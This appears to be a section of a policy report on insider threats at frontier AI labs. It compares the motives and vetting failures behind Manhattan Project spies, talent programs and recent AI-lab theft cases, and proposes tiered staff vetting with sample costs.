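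Kurnakov asked Hall why he thought he should reveal American secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall replied that it was the only country anyone could trust with "such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he said, the Soviets should at least know about it, so that no one could blackmail them at a peace conference. Hall then handed over a report he had already written.

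Hall had belonged to the Young Communist League but had cooled toward it because he found its leaders narrow-minded. He also worried that people would have nothing to strive for once communism had made everyone's life good. He might therefore have passed a check for active party members. His argument for spying was at least as much about the balance of power as about communism.

These notes should be read with some caution. *Alexander Vassiliev*, a profile on a website about the Alger Hiss spy case, points out that Vassiliev was not a trained researcher and often copied only the documents that caught his eye, or summarized them. Kurnakov also had a reason to persuade Moscow that his visitor was sincere. But Hall gave much the same reason in 1997, when he said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

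### Volunteers and recruits

Hall was plainly a volunteer. When Kurnakov did not introduce him to a Soviet official within a few days, Hall sent his friend Saville Sax to the Soviet consulate with another copy of the report.

It is harder to say whether Fuchs volunteered or was recruited. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* describes him as volunteering in 1942, but KGB officers wrote that Soviet military intelligence had recruited him in August 1941 on the recommendation of a German Communist. He probably decided to spy on his own and then asked his friends for an introduction.

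Other sources on the bomb got involved through people they already trusted:

| Source | How it began | Attitude to money |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Through a fellow German Communist | Accepted occasional gifts early on; refused $1,000 in 1945, saying the Soviets needed it more |
| Theodore Hall | Approached the Soviets himself | No known payment for his information |
| David Greenglass | His wife passed on a request from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg | Took $500 from a courier |
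| Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at Cambridge | Through a Communist friend, to whom he had already given a report | Objected when the KGB gave him more than his expenses |
| "Quantum", a scientist in the United States | Told the KGB about his theoretical work | "Swayed only by money", in Moscow's opinion |

The KGB was dissatisfied with its own recruiting. In August 1944 Moscow scolded the New York station because a stranger had delivered a valuable secret document to the consulate and nobody had found out who he was. In a plan from early November, the KGB complained that the station had recruited only one agent on the bomb project, who did not know whom he was helping. By then Hall had already volunteered. He became one of the station's two best sources, and the KGB had taken over the other, Fuchs, from Soviet military intelligence.

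A source who spied out of belief could still refuse a request. Russell McNutt, the engineer who supplied plant designs, had a chance to work at Oak Ridge, where the KGB had no agents. He declined because he liked his New York apartment, ran a summer hotel in which he had invested $20,000, and would have earned only $5 a week more. Moscow told its officers to appeal to his sense of duty and offer him extra pay, but he still did not go.

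One early lead came in March 1942, when Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, mentioned to an old friend that a single bomb might destroy New York. The friend, who worked for the KGB, scoffed. Hiskey got angry and said more than he intended, including that he was working on the bomb, then swore his friend to secrecy. An AI researcher may also be tempted to say too much if a friend laughs at a rumored breakthrough.

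The main lesson about recruitment also applies to AI labs. Watching for foreign intelligence officers who approach employees would not have caught Hall or Greenglass. Moscow preferred to deal with Greenglass through Rosenberg because meetings between relatives do not arouse suspicion. Employees need to know that a request can come from a friend, and that they can report it without getting into trouble.

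### What later American spies wanted

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) is a Pentagon office founded after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. It keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage and related crimes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used published sources to code the characteristics and motives of 209 people, and grouped them by when their crimes began.

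Money was a motive for 41 percent of those who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 28 percent of the 67 people who began between 1990 and 2015. In this last group, divided loyalties came second, at 22 percent. This category covers attachment to another country or cause, and is the closest of Herbig's motives to ideology, which has no category of its own. Disgruntlement and ingratiation, the wish to please or help somebody, nearly tied for third. More people than before also wanted recognition.

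Sixty percent of this group volunteered, usually by contacting a foreign embassy. Of the rest, foreign intelligence services recruited most, but family or friends recruited 40 percent, as Rosenberg had recruited Greenglass. Only about a third of the whole group was ever paid.

The money motive fell partly because the study counted different kinds of people in the last group. Almost everyone in the earlier groups committed classic espionage, giving national defense secrets to a foreign government. The last group includes more leakers, unregistered foreign agents, people who broke export laws and people who stole trade secrets, because the authorities increasingly treated such conduct as espionage. About 15 of the 67 people in it fall outside the classic category. If money motivated none of those 15, it motivated about 36 percent of the other 52. The change in who was counted can therefore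 explain at most about half of the drop from 45 to 28 percent.

The numbers are also small. The gap between money and divided loyalties in the last group is about four people. Anyone who began spying in 2012 but had not been caught by the time of the study would be missing from it.

The study's most serious limitation is that, like the list of seven nuclear insiders, it covers only known spies. Payments leave traces in bank accounts and spending, so investigators may find paid spies more easily than unpaid ones. The FBI suspected Hall by the early 1950s, but the government never prosecuted him and the public did not learn of him until the 1990s. Until then, a study based on published sources would have missed the most important American volunteer of the war.

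Herbig's subjects also worked in different conditions from AI researchers. Three-quarters of the recent group were civilians and the rest were in the military. A growing share were contractors or had no security clearance. Few had much chance of getting rich legally. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common each motive will be at an AI lab. The high share of volunteers and the role of friends are more useful, because they also appear in the wartime files, which are a separate source.

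Birthplace would have been a poor way to screen for spies. Secrecy News' *The Changing Face*, on an earlier study by Herbig, reported that 65 percent of American spies were native born. Naturalized citizens were overrepresented, because the native-born share of the population is higher than that, but a rule aimed at them would have missed about two-thirds of the spies.

### Talent programs

A government can acquire foreign know-how without recruiting spies by offering scientists money and good positions to bring their expertise home. China has the largest such effort, with more than 470 talent programs run by national, provincial and city governments and by individual institutions, according to Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022).

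The programs start early in a career. One pays for doctoral students to train abroad, favors research on technologies the state wants, and requires the students by contract to return. Scientists who stay abroad can also earn money. A 2001 government document listed services China would reward, including part-time work in China, joint research and help in training Chinese staff at foreign institutions. A scientist who joins a program typically has to host visitors from China, often without the scientist's institution abroad knowing about the contract.

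The best-known program, Thousand Talents, began in 2008. It offered members about $155,000 for themselves and $465,000 to $775,000 for research. A branch for scientists under 40 offered about half as much personal money and a smaller research grant. In 2019 China merged both into a broader recruitment plan.

Strider counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. Thirteen of the 15 permanent staff joined a Chinese government talent program, and at least one had held a clearance for top secret nuclear information. Some returnees later worked on hypersonic weapons, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground. One of them, Zhao Yusheng, had received at least $19.8 million in American government grants during his 18 years at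 the laboratory, some of it for research on such warheads.

Strider said it was not suggesting that anyone had broken the law. Scientists are normally free to change jobs, accept grants and use skills they learned from unclassified work. They commit a crime if they take classified or export-controlled information, or lie about the job or grant to an employer or funder entitled to know.

Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to falsely telling a counterintelligence officer that China's Thousand Talents program had not recruited him. A judge sentenced him to five years of probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors charged him with making false statements, not with giving China any secrets.

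The counts in Strider's report show less than they seem to. More than nine in ten of the returnees were never permanent staff, and Strider accepts that postdocs and visitors had no access to the most sensitive work. The report does not compare the returnees with the Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States, so it cannot show how likely a hire was to leave. It also cannot separate what the returnees learned at Los Alamos from what they already knew. Asia Times pointed out that Strider sells services for reducing the risks it describes. A letter to the Energy Department from Rep. Waltz's office (2022) dropped Strider's careful wording, repeating the figure of 162 but describing the scientists as having returned "to support the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

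For an AI lab, talent programs are closer to competition for staff than to espionage. Los Alamos could not stop a foreign postdoc from going home, and a private company can't either. In 2019, however, the Energy Department restricted its own staff and contractors from taking part in foreign talent programs. A lab's contracts can similarly require everyone to disclose outside jobs, grants and obligations to train other people, whichever country or company they involve. Lookman's lie was a crime because he told it to the government. Telling the same lie to a private lab would usually be grounds for dismissal instead, but it is still worth asking staff about these ties.

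### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had installed it about two days earlier and hidden it in toilet paper. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

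On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He is presumed innocent.

The complaint relies partly on security cameras, which recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Footage from October 5 shows a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, looking behind the television after OpenAI had found the recorder. Prosecutors say OpenAI found a second device that day in an unattended bag. The FBI says he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant a recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

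In mid-October, Constantin (2026) noted in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that the first filings did not allege a motive, describe what the recorder had captured, or allege that a foreign government had directed the engineer. OpenAI said that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors disclosed that the engineer, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

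Later filings contain much more about Saudi Arabia. Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture there, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing. Prosecutors say that in May 2026 the royal wrote to him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and that he answered "100", slang for complete agreement.

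Prosecutors also say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, and AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and subject. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) reported that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government and that many may contain trade secrets. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) added an allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

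A magistrate judge ordered Alfozan held without bail on October 19, calling the risk that he would not appear in court "significant", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The judge cited the Saudi government's offer to pay toward his bail and the plane tickets it had bought for his wife and child. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the tickets. The court released him in late November on a $1 million bond. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported that his lawyer looked forward to defending the case. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing on the request was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

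If the allegations about the royal are true, he appealed to Alfozan's patriotism and offered him a role in building something at home. That pitch resembles a talent program's more than Soviet recruitment in the 1940s. An engineer may legally discuss such a job, accept it and buy a one-way ticket. The alleged crime is the recording, and prosecutors still have to prove both that Alfozan made it and that he intended to. The contacts would help explain a theft, but they don't show that one took place or that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for it.

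### Theft for a competitor

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. The company also alleged that he tried to hide what he had done and later admitted taking files. In early September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI as a precaution, without finding that he had stolen anything.

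An engineer could do what these allegations describe without a foreign state's involvement, an ideological motive or a need for money. He may want to start well at a rival, or may think of work he did himself as partly his own. The nuclear programs had little experience of insiders taking work to a rival, but it is an everyday possibility at an AI lab, where staff are free to join competitors.

An insider can also have more than one motive. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. He had founded a startup in China and applied to a talent program in Shanghai. A lab that assigns foreign espionage to one team and departing employees to another could miss someone like him.

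### Beliefs that could move AI staff

Nationalism has the clearest nuclear precedent. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, A.Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his expertise. The messages attributed to Alfozan are the closest parallel at a frontier lab, but they remain allegations. Patriotism can also lead an employee to report a foreign approach, out of loyalty to the lab's home country.

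Some people believe that everyone should have access to powerful models. In two cases, model weights leaked after a company shared them with outsiders, but neither case shows that a lab's own employee acted on this belief. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online, for reasons that never became clear, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, blamed the leak of an older model on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

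An insider who believed a model should be available to everybody would be harder to stop than Hall was. Hall had to find a Soviet official, and his first attempts were clumsy enough that someone watching him might have noticed. The insider would only have to upload the model. There would be no buyer to investigate, and the lab could not get the file back.

AI lab employees who fear their employer's conduct have so far mostly criticized it openly. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff warn the public about risks. The same year, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, the essayist who now argues for much stricter security. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, and that he had removed anything sensitive first. His case shows that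 a company and an employee can disagree about what counts as a leak, but it has little in common with giving a model to a foreign government.

Hall thought that one country would soon have a weapon it could use to dictate to all the others, and that giving the weapon to a second country would make the world safer. An AI researcher who expects one company or government to gain decisive power from AI could plausibly reach the same conclusion, though there is no public evidence that anyone at a lab has. Such a person might well be conscientious and well informed, and might take the lab's public warnings about AI more seriously than its managers do.

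But Hall's belief would be a poor warning sign. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr also feared what would happen if the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, and he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about it. They refused, and he passed on no secrets. Soviet military intelligence began cultivating Oppenheimer, who had left-wing sympathies, in 1942. By the following January the KGB had noted that recruiting him did not seem possible. Many people at Los Alamos shared some of Hall's opinions, and almost none of them spied. A lab that treats such opinions as suspicious will mostly flag loyal people and teach the others to keep quiet. It would do better to give worried staff someone to complain to with the power to act, although Hall might have gone to the Soviets anyway.

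### Warning signs when staff are already rich

Government investigators traditionally look for debt and unexplained wealth. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, paid cash for a $540,000 house that he could not have afforded on his government salary. At a frontier lab, an employee who buys an expensive house has usually sold some shares. Wealth is therefore nearly useless as a warning sign among senior researchers. Debt is probably rare among them, although someone who borrowed against shares can still get into financial trouble.

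Both signs are still useful for assessing people without large shareholdings, such as guards, data center technicians, many contractors and recent hires. Some of them can reach sensitive rooms or machines. A lab that drops financial checks because its researchers are millionaires would ignore the people to whom a bribe might matter most.

Wealth also changes what a recruiter must offer. The personal payment from Thousand Talents would have been about 2 percent of what Li allegedly made from selling his shares. A foreign government is more likely to tempt a rich researcher with a laboratory to run, a large supply of chips or a leading role in a national project. Ego may describe that motive better than money. Job talks are a weak warning sign on their own, because good AI researchers get offers all the time.

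Share ownership gives the lab some protection, since an employee who steals may lose unvested stock and reduce the value of the rest. This protection weakens once the employee has sold. Selling stock is normal, so a lab should not treat it as suspicious by itself. But when someone resigns, the lab has a good reason to review what that person recently copied, and it can do so for everyone who leaves, without guessing at motives.

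Herbig includes personal crises among the possible triggers for insider threats. AI lab employees can go through a divorce, a bereavement or a bitter argument over credit for a discovery however well they are paid, so this warning sign applies fairly well to them. Most people in a crisis steal nothing, so a crisis is a better reason to offer help than to open an investigation.

The most useful signs are actions that an employee's job does not explain, such as searching for executives' travel plans, repeatedly going to a meeting room without an invitation or hiding a second employer. A lab can look for these signs in any employee, rich or poor, without knowing whether the person wants money, admires another country or thinks the company is dangerous. They would still have been little help against Fuchs at Los Alamos, because his work required the secrets he passed on.

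## Vetting staff before hiring and during employment

Officials had a better chance of stopping Fuchs earlier, when they decided whether to let him into the bomb program. They had a correct report that he had been an active Communist but let him in anyway.

### What British officials did with the evidence

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable about his party work, including election speeches. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), which draws on then newly released files of MI5, the British security service, reports that British officials did not take the information seriously because it came from the Gestapo. Prime Minister Clement Attlee said after Fuchs's trial that officials had looked into the tip and found no support for it, but Reynolds found no sign in the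 files that anyone had examined it.

Officials were right to distrust the Gestapo, which had reason to make trouble for refugees, but they could have asked people who knew Fuchs. Max Born, his supervisor at Edinburgh, later wrote that Fuchs "never concealed" his communism. Nevill Mott, his professor at Bristol, remembered him playing the prosecutor in readings of Stalin's treason trials "with a cold venom". Both recollections appear in Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a blog post very critical of the people who helped Fuchs's career. They date from after his conviction, so hindsight may have influenced them.

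In 1941 Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs for secret work at Birmingham. MI5 asked the city's chief constable whether Fuchs had attracted attention for his politics. The chief constable replied that Fuchs had not, that he claimed only a "passive" interest in politics, and that Peierls, the man trying to hire him, had vouched for him.

Peierls's account, in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, shows how the need for talent shaped the decision. Officials at first told Peierls not to explain the project to Fuchs. He replied that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". Fuchs started in May 1941, and according to Coldspur the formal checks dragged on for months afterwards. Britain also cleared a significant number of other scientists with communist beliefs because winning the war came first, according to *‘What did you do to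 them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023).

Doubts about Fuchs came up at least four times, and each time officials mainly checked whether he was politically active in Britain. In 1943 the MI5 officer Daphne Bosanquet thought he could safely stay in his job because he had caused no apparent trouble there. Based on a two-week check of his mail, she also thought it unlikely that he was in close touch with anyone of interest. By then he had been in contact with the Soviet embassy for more than a year. Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes objected, without effect, that a man like Fuchs would probably not cause trouble but might well pass on information.

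An AI lab could easily repeat these mistakes. A research lead who has spent months recruiting a candidate with rare skills will press the security team to hurry, as Peierls did, and may also be the person who knows the candidate best. The lesson applies to AI labs with little change. Someone with no stake in the hire should decide what the candidate can access, and should not treat a clean record as proof of loyalty.

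### Why American officials did not check

When Fuchs sailed to New York in late 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's vetting of him. According to the FBI's file on the case, British representatives assured General Groves that their security service had cleared every member of the British team. The Manhattan Project never asked for an investigation of any of them. The FBI could not easily have started one itself, because it had agreed in April 1943 to investigate people on the project only if military intelligence asked.

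The assurance left out facts that an American reviewer would have wanted. In 1944 Major Garrett of MI5 wrote that it "would not appear desirable" to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. MI5 had also persuaded itself that the move reduced the risk. Garrett thought Fuchs would find it hard to contact communists in the United States, but Fuchs met his Soviet courier there.

The same thing happened after the war. In October 1947 a British official in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program, to clear Fuchs for a visit. The commission cleared him by letter 16 days later, without sending his name to the FBI. Its general manager later explained that the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours".

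A name check might have found warning signs about Fuchs. By the autumn of 1949 the FBI could tell the British that a captured German document listed him among Soviet agents and Communists. His name was also in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom a court had acquitted in an earlier spy case. Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts had married a man who had belonged to the Communist Party. It is uncertain how much of this the FBI could have found in 1947.

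In March 1950, days after Fuchs's conviction, the FBI proposed that a foreign service provide a written report on anyone it cleared, and that the person fill in a questionnaire. This is still good advice for AI labs, which rely on other people's checks when they take over a startup's staff or hire someone who used to hold a government clearance. A lab should ask what the earlier check covered, when it took place and what kind of access it was for, although privacy rules will often limit the answer.

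### Looking again after granting access

British officials had several chances to reconsider Fuchs as he moved from Birmingham to New York, Los Alamos and Harwell. In 1946 the MI5 officer Michael Serpell warned that Fuchs's quiet political behavior did not reduce the danger at all. Reynolds reports that MI5 ignored the warning.

Later that year Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, raised his own concerns, and MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. Kassimeris and Price explain that MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. He stayed at Harwell and later resumed spying.

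Surveillance could show only what Fuchs did while MI5 was watching. Even the 1949 investigation, which began after American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages pointing to him, produced no evidence of espionage, according to The National Archives. His conviction rested entirely on his confession. Searching harder for proof of spying in 1947 would therefore probably not have helped. MI5 needed to decide whether someone with his known past should have the highest level of access, and it already had the information to do so.

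A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs would also have excluded other left-wing scientists, nearly all of them loyal, at a time when Britain and the United States feared a German bomb. Frontier labs face a milder form of this trade-off, since they compete for scarce people and a rival will gladly hire anyone they turn away. Unlike wartime Britain, a lab can usually hire someone without giving them access to everything.

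### How a government clearance works

Fuchs got roughly what Britain later called negative vetting, in which officials checked a name against MI5 and criminal records without interviewing the person or telling him. In the early 1950s Britain added positive vetting, a more intrusive inquiry into a person's finances, drinking and private life, including homosexuality. Historians disagree about why Britain added it. Kassimeris and Price stress the need to reassure the Americans after Fuchs. Daniel Lomas thinks the defection of two British diplomats in 1951 drove the change, according to Gonzales's (2026) review of his book, *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*.

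In the modern American clearance process, the agency first grades each position by the damage its holder could do to national security. The holder of a "critical-sensitive" position, for example, could do exceptionally grave damage. Higher grades require deeper investigations.

The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money, drugs and crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records, and for the higher grades they interview the candidate, former colleagues and neighbors. Some agencies also give a polygraph test.

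Next, an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant access, using a rulebook called Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For instance, a large debt counts against someone, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the person is paying it off. The adjudicator weighs the whole record and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

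The government used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years, depending on the clearance level. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and public records for new information about clearance holders.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the position | Which jobs need the deepest checks | Access that goes beyond the job title, such as Khan's |
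| Questionnaire and investigation | False histories, undeclared foreign ties, debts, party membership | A belief the person has never voiced; a contact nobody else knows about |
| Decision under SEAD-4 | Whether the known facts add up to an unacceptable risk | Anything the investigators did not find |
| Continuous vetting | New arrests, debts and lawsuits | Recruitment by a friend; unpaid spying; a change of loyalty |

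A full investigation would have been most likely to catch Koval, the radiation monitor at Oak Ridge, who had lived in the Soviet Union from 1932 to 1940. Fuchs would have had to admit his party membership or lie about it, and either answer would have given an adjudicator grounds to refuse him. Hall would have been harder to stop before he was hired, because he had not yet made contact with the Soviets.

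Clearances still fail to stop some insiders. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets online in 2023, both had clearances. Gonzales also reports Lomas's broader criticism that officials design vetting around the threat of the moment. Britain screened for Germans in the First World War and for communists after 1920. In 1941, when Britain was at war with Germany, Fuchs's record of opposing the Nazis counted in his favor. A lab that asked its staff only about China would make a similar mistake, and would not have asked about the Saudi contacts that prosecutors allege in the OpenAI case.

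### Matching the check to the access

A private company cannot issue a clearance or search intelligence files, but it can copy the practice of grading positions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on foreign staff at American labs, proposes three depths of check:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration or citizenship status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.
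- Those who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities, would also go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, using factors from SEAD-4, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The proposal builds on technology control plans, the written rules that defense, aerospace and semiconductor firms use to decide who may access export-controlled technology. These firms need such plans because the deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

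Labs have to adapt the information security element. An aerospace firm can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI model can answer a question with controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff type into internal models and what the models output. The logs would also help the lab work out what happened if it later had to report a violation.

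The article's contacts review draws on section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The employer must either rely on a clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

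An American lab can copy this test's questions but cannot treat a good result as permission to share controlled data, because the section applies to approved foreign companies that employ people from other countries. The countries of concern are mainly those under American arms embargoes, which include China but not Saudi Arabia. Almost everyone who grew up in China has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, if only by phoning their parents. If reviewers count every such call, the test becomes in effect a nationality ban, in a field where, according to Just Security, roughly 70 percent of leading American researchers were born or educated abroad. Reviewers should look for contacts that someone hides or cannot explain, or that come with money, obligations or requests for information.

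Some people will need an export license whatever the review finds. Each application covers one person, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licenses to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests excluding them from tests meant to draw weapons information out of a model, rather than from models in general. That would be much narrower than the restriction the Commerce Department briefly imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, which covered all foreign staff.

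The SL5 Task Force, a group writing a standard for RAND's highest security level, also proposes scaling vetting, monitoring and access controls to the sensitivity of the role. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and research. It lists vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities, but not among the ten that its experts rated most important.

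The three depths of check are based on access to models and weights, so a researcher who knows the lab's best training methods but cannot copy the weights might get only a light review. That would be like vetting the guards at the plutonium store more closely than Fuchs. A lab should put people who know the details of unpublished methods at least in the middle group.

### Legal limits on what a lab can ask

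Most American frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs background reports that employers buy from outside firms. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The candidate can ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonprofit that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. He has a point, since a real agent who saw the assessment would learn which of his contacts the lab had noticed. But seeing it also lets an innocent candidate discover that investigators have confused him with someone of the same name. For most labs, the law's process will do little harm in ordinary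 background checks and will be a real obstacle only for the most sensitive jobs.

Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI roles. It also suggests that the government, which offered labs help with vetting in a June 2026 memorandum, could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. This arrangement would solve the disclosure problem, but the lab, like Groves, would receive a verdict without the evidence behind it. The lab would at least need to know how thorough the check was and when to ask for another.

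Anti-discrimination law also limits vetting. Federal law forbids most employers to reject people because of their national origin. It also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. These protections still apply when employers check that they are following export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks, even though permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the export rules.

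California also restricts employers' control over the political activities of their staff, so a lab would run a serious legal risk by asking candidates about their politics, as MI5 asked about Fuchs's. Asking everyone about conduct, such as outside jobs and requests for confidential information, is safer and probably more useful.

### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic warned in its 2026 securities filing that it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and that it expects this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). The company does not say in the filing that any of them were hired.

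The nuclear cases offer little guidance on impostors, because Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval all worked under their own names. Remote work has made it much more practical to hold a job under a false identity. In one case, an Arizona woman kept company laptops in her home so that North Korean workers could pose as Americans and hold remote jobs at more than 300 companies.

An ordinary background check can make an impostor look safer if he has stolen the identity of someone with a clean record, because the criminal, credit and restricted-party searches will return that person's results. A lab therefore has to confirm that the applicant is who he claims to be before it searches any records. It can meet every new employee in person, inspect original documents, check that the person is the one it interviewed, and call former employers on numbers it has found independently. It should do this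 for everyone, since an impostor hired for a minor job can look for a way into more sensitive systems.

Identity checks do not stop a genuine employee from changing sides later. The same filing warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from the American intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

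### An example: a lab with 4,000 employees

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and sorts them into three tiers. Labs do not publish what they spend on vetting, so the prices here are assumptions chosen to show how the costs compare.

| Tier | Who is in it | Checks before access | Checks afterwards | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 people without access to unreleased models or unpublished methods | Identity in person, legal status, past jobs, government lists | Automatic list searches | $150 each, $480,000 in all | $20 each, $64,000 in all |
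| 2 | 750 people who use unreleased models, run dangerous-capability tests or know the details of training methods | Tier 1 checks, plus a questionnaire and interview about foreign contacts and outside obligations | A yearly update, and a new review after a change of role | $1,000 each, $750,000 in all | $300 each, $225,000 in all |
| 3 | 50 people who could move weights, disable safeguards or give someone else that power | Tier 2 checks, plus interviews with former colleagues, a financial review and a decision by people outside the team | Continuous records checks with the employee's consent, and a yearly interview | $10,000 each, $500,000 in all | $3,000 each, $150,000 in all |

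The lab would spend $1.73 million upfront and about $440,000 a year after that. Giving everyone the tier 3 check would cost $40 million upfront, mostly for checks on people who have no access to anything very sensitive.

The size of tier 2 is the hardest thing to control. If the lab lets 2,500 people write code with an unreleased model, tier 2 grows to at least that number and the initial cost rises to about $3.2 million. A frontier lab can afford this, but finding reviewers is harder. At six hours each, 2,500 reviews would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. The lab would be tempted to replace the interview with a form, and would then learn only what people chose to write down.

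Refusing people would probably hurt a lab more than running the checks would, and British figures suggest how many it might refuse. According to Gonzales, Britain processed 233,000 negative vetting cases in 1967 and rejected 2,373 current officials and 3,790 applicants, or 2.6 percent in all. In 2001 the rejection rate for defense vetting was 0.2 percent. A lab that applied one standard to all 4,000 employees would reject about 106 people at the first rate and 8 at the second. If it applied that standard only to tier 3, it would reject one person or nobody. These rates come from a different country and very different checks, so they show only the likely scale.

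A person who fails the tier 3 review can often still do a tier 1 or tier 2 job. Reviewers can then refuse access more easily when they are unsure, because they are not ending someone's career on a suspicion. New staff can also start in tier 1 while the deeper checks continue, if managers do not pass them the secrets early. Peierls had insisted that no such arrangement was possible for Fuchs.

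## Polygraph tests and the problem of rare spies

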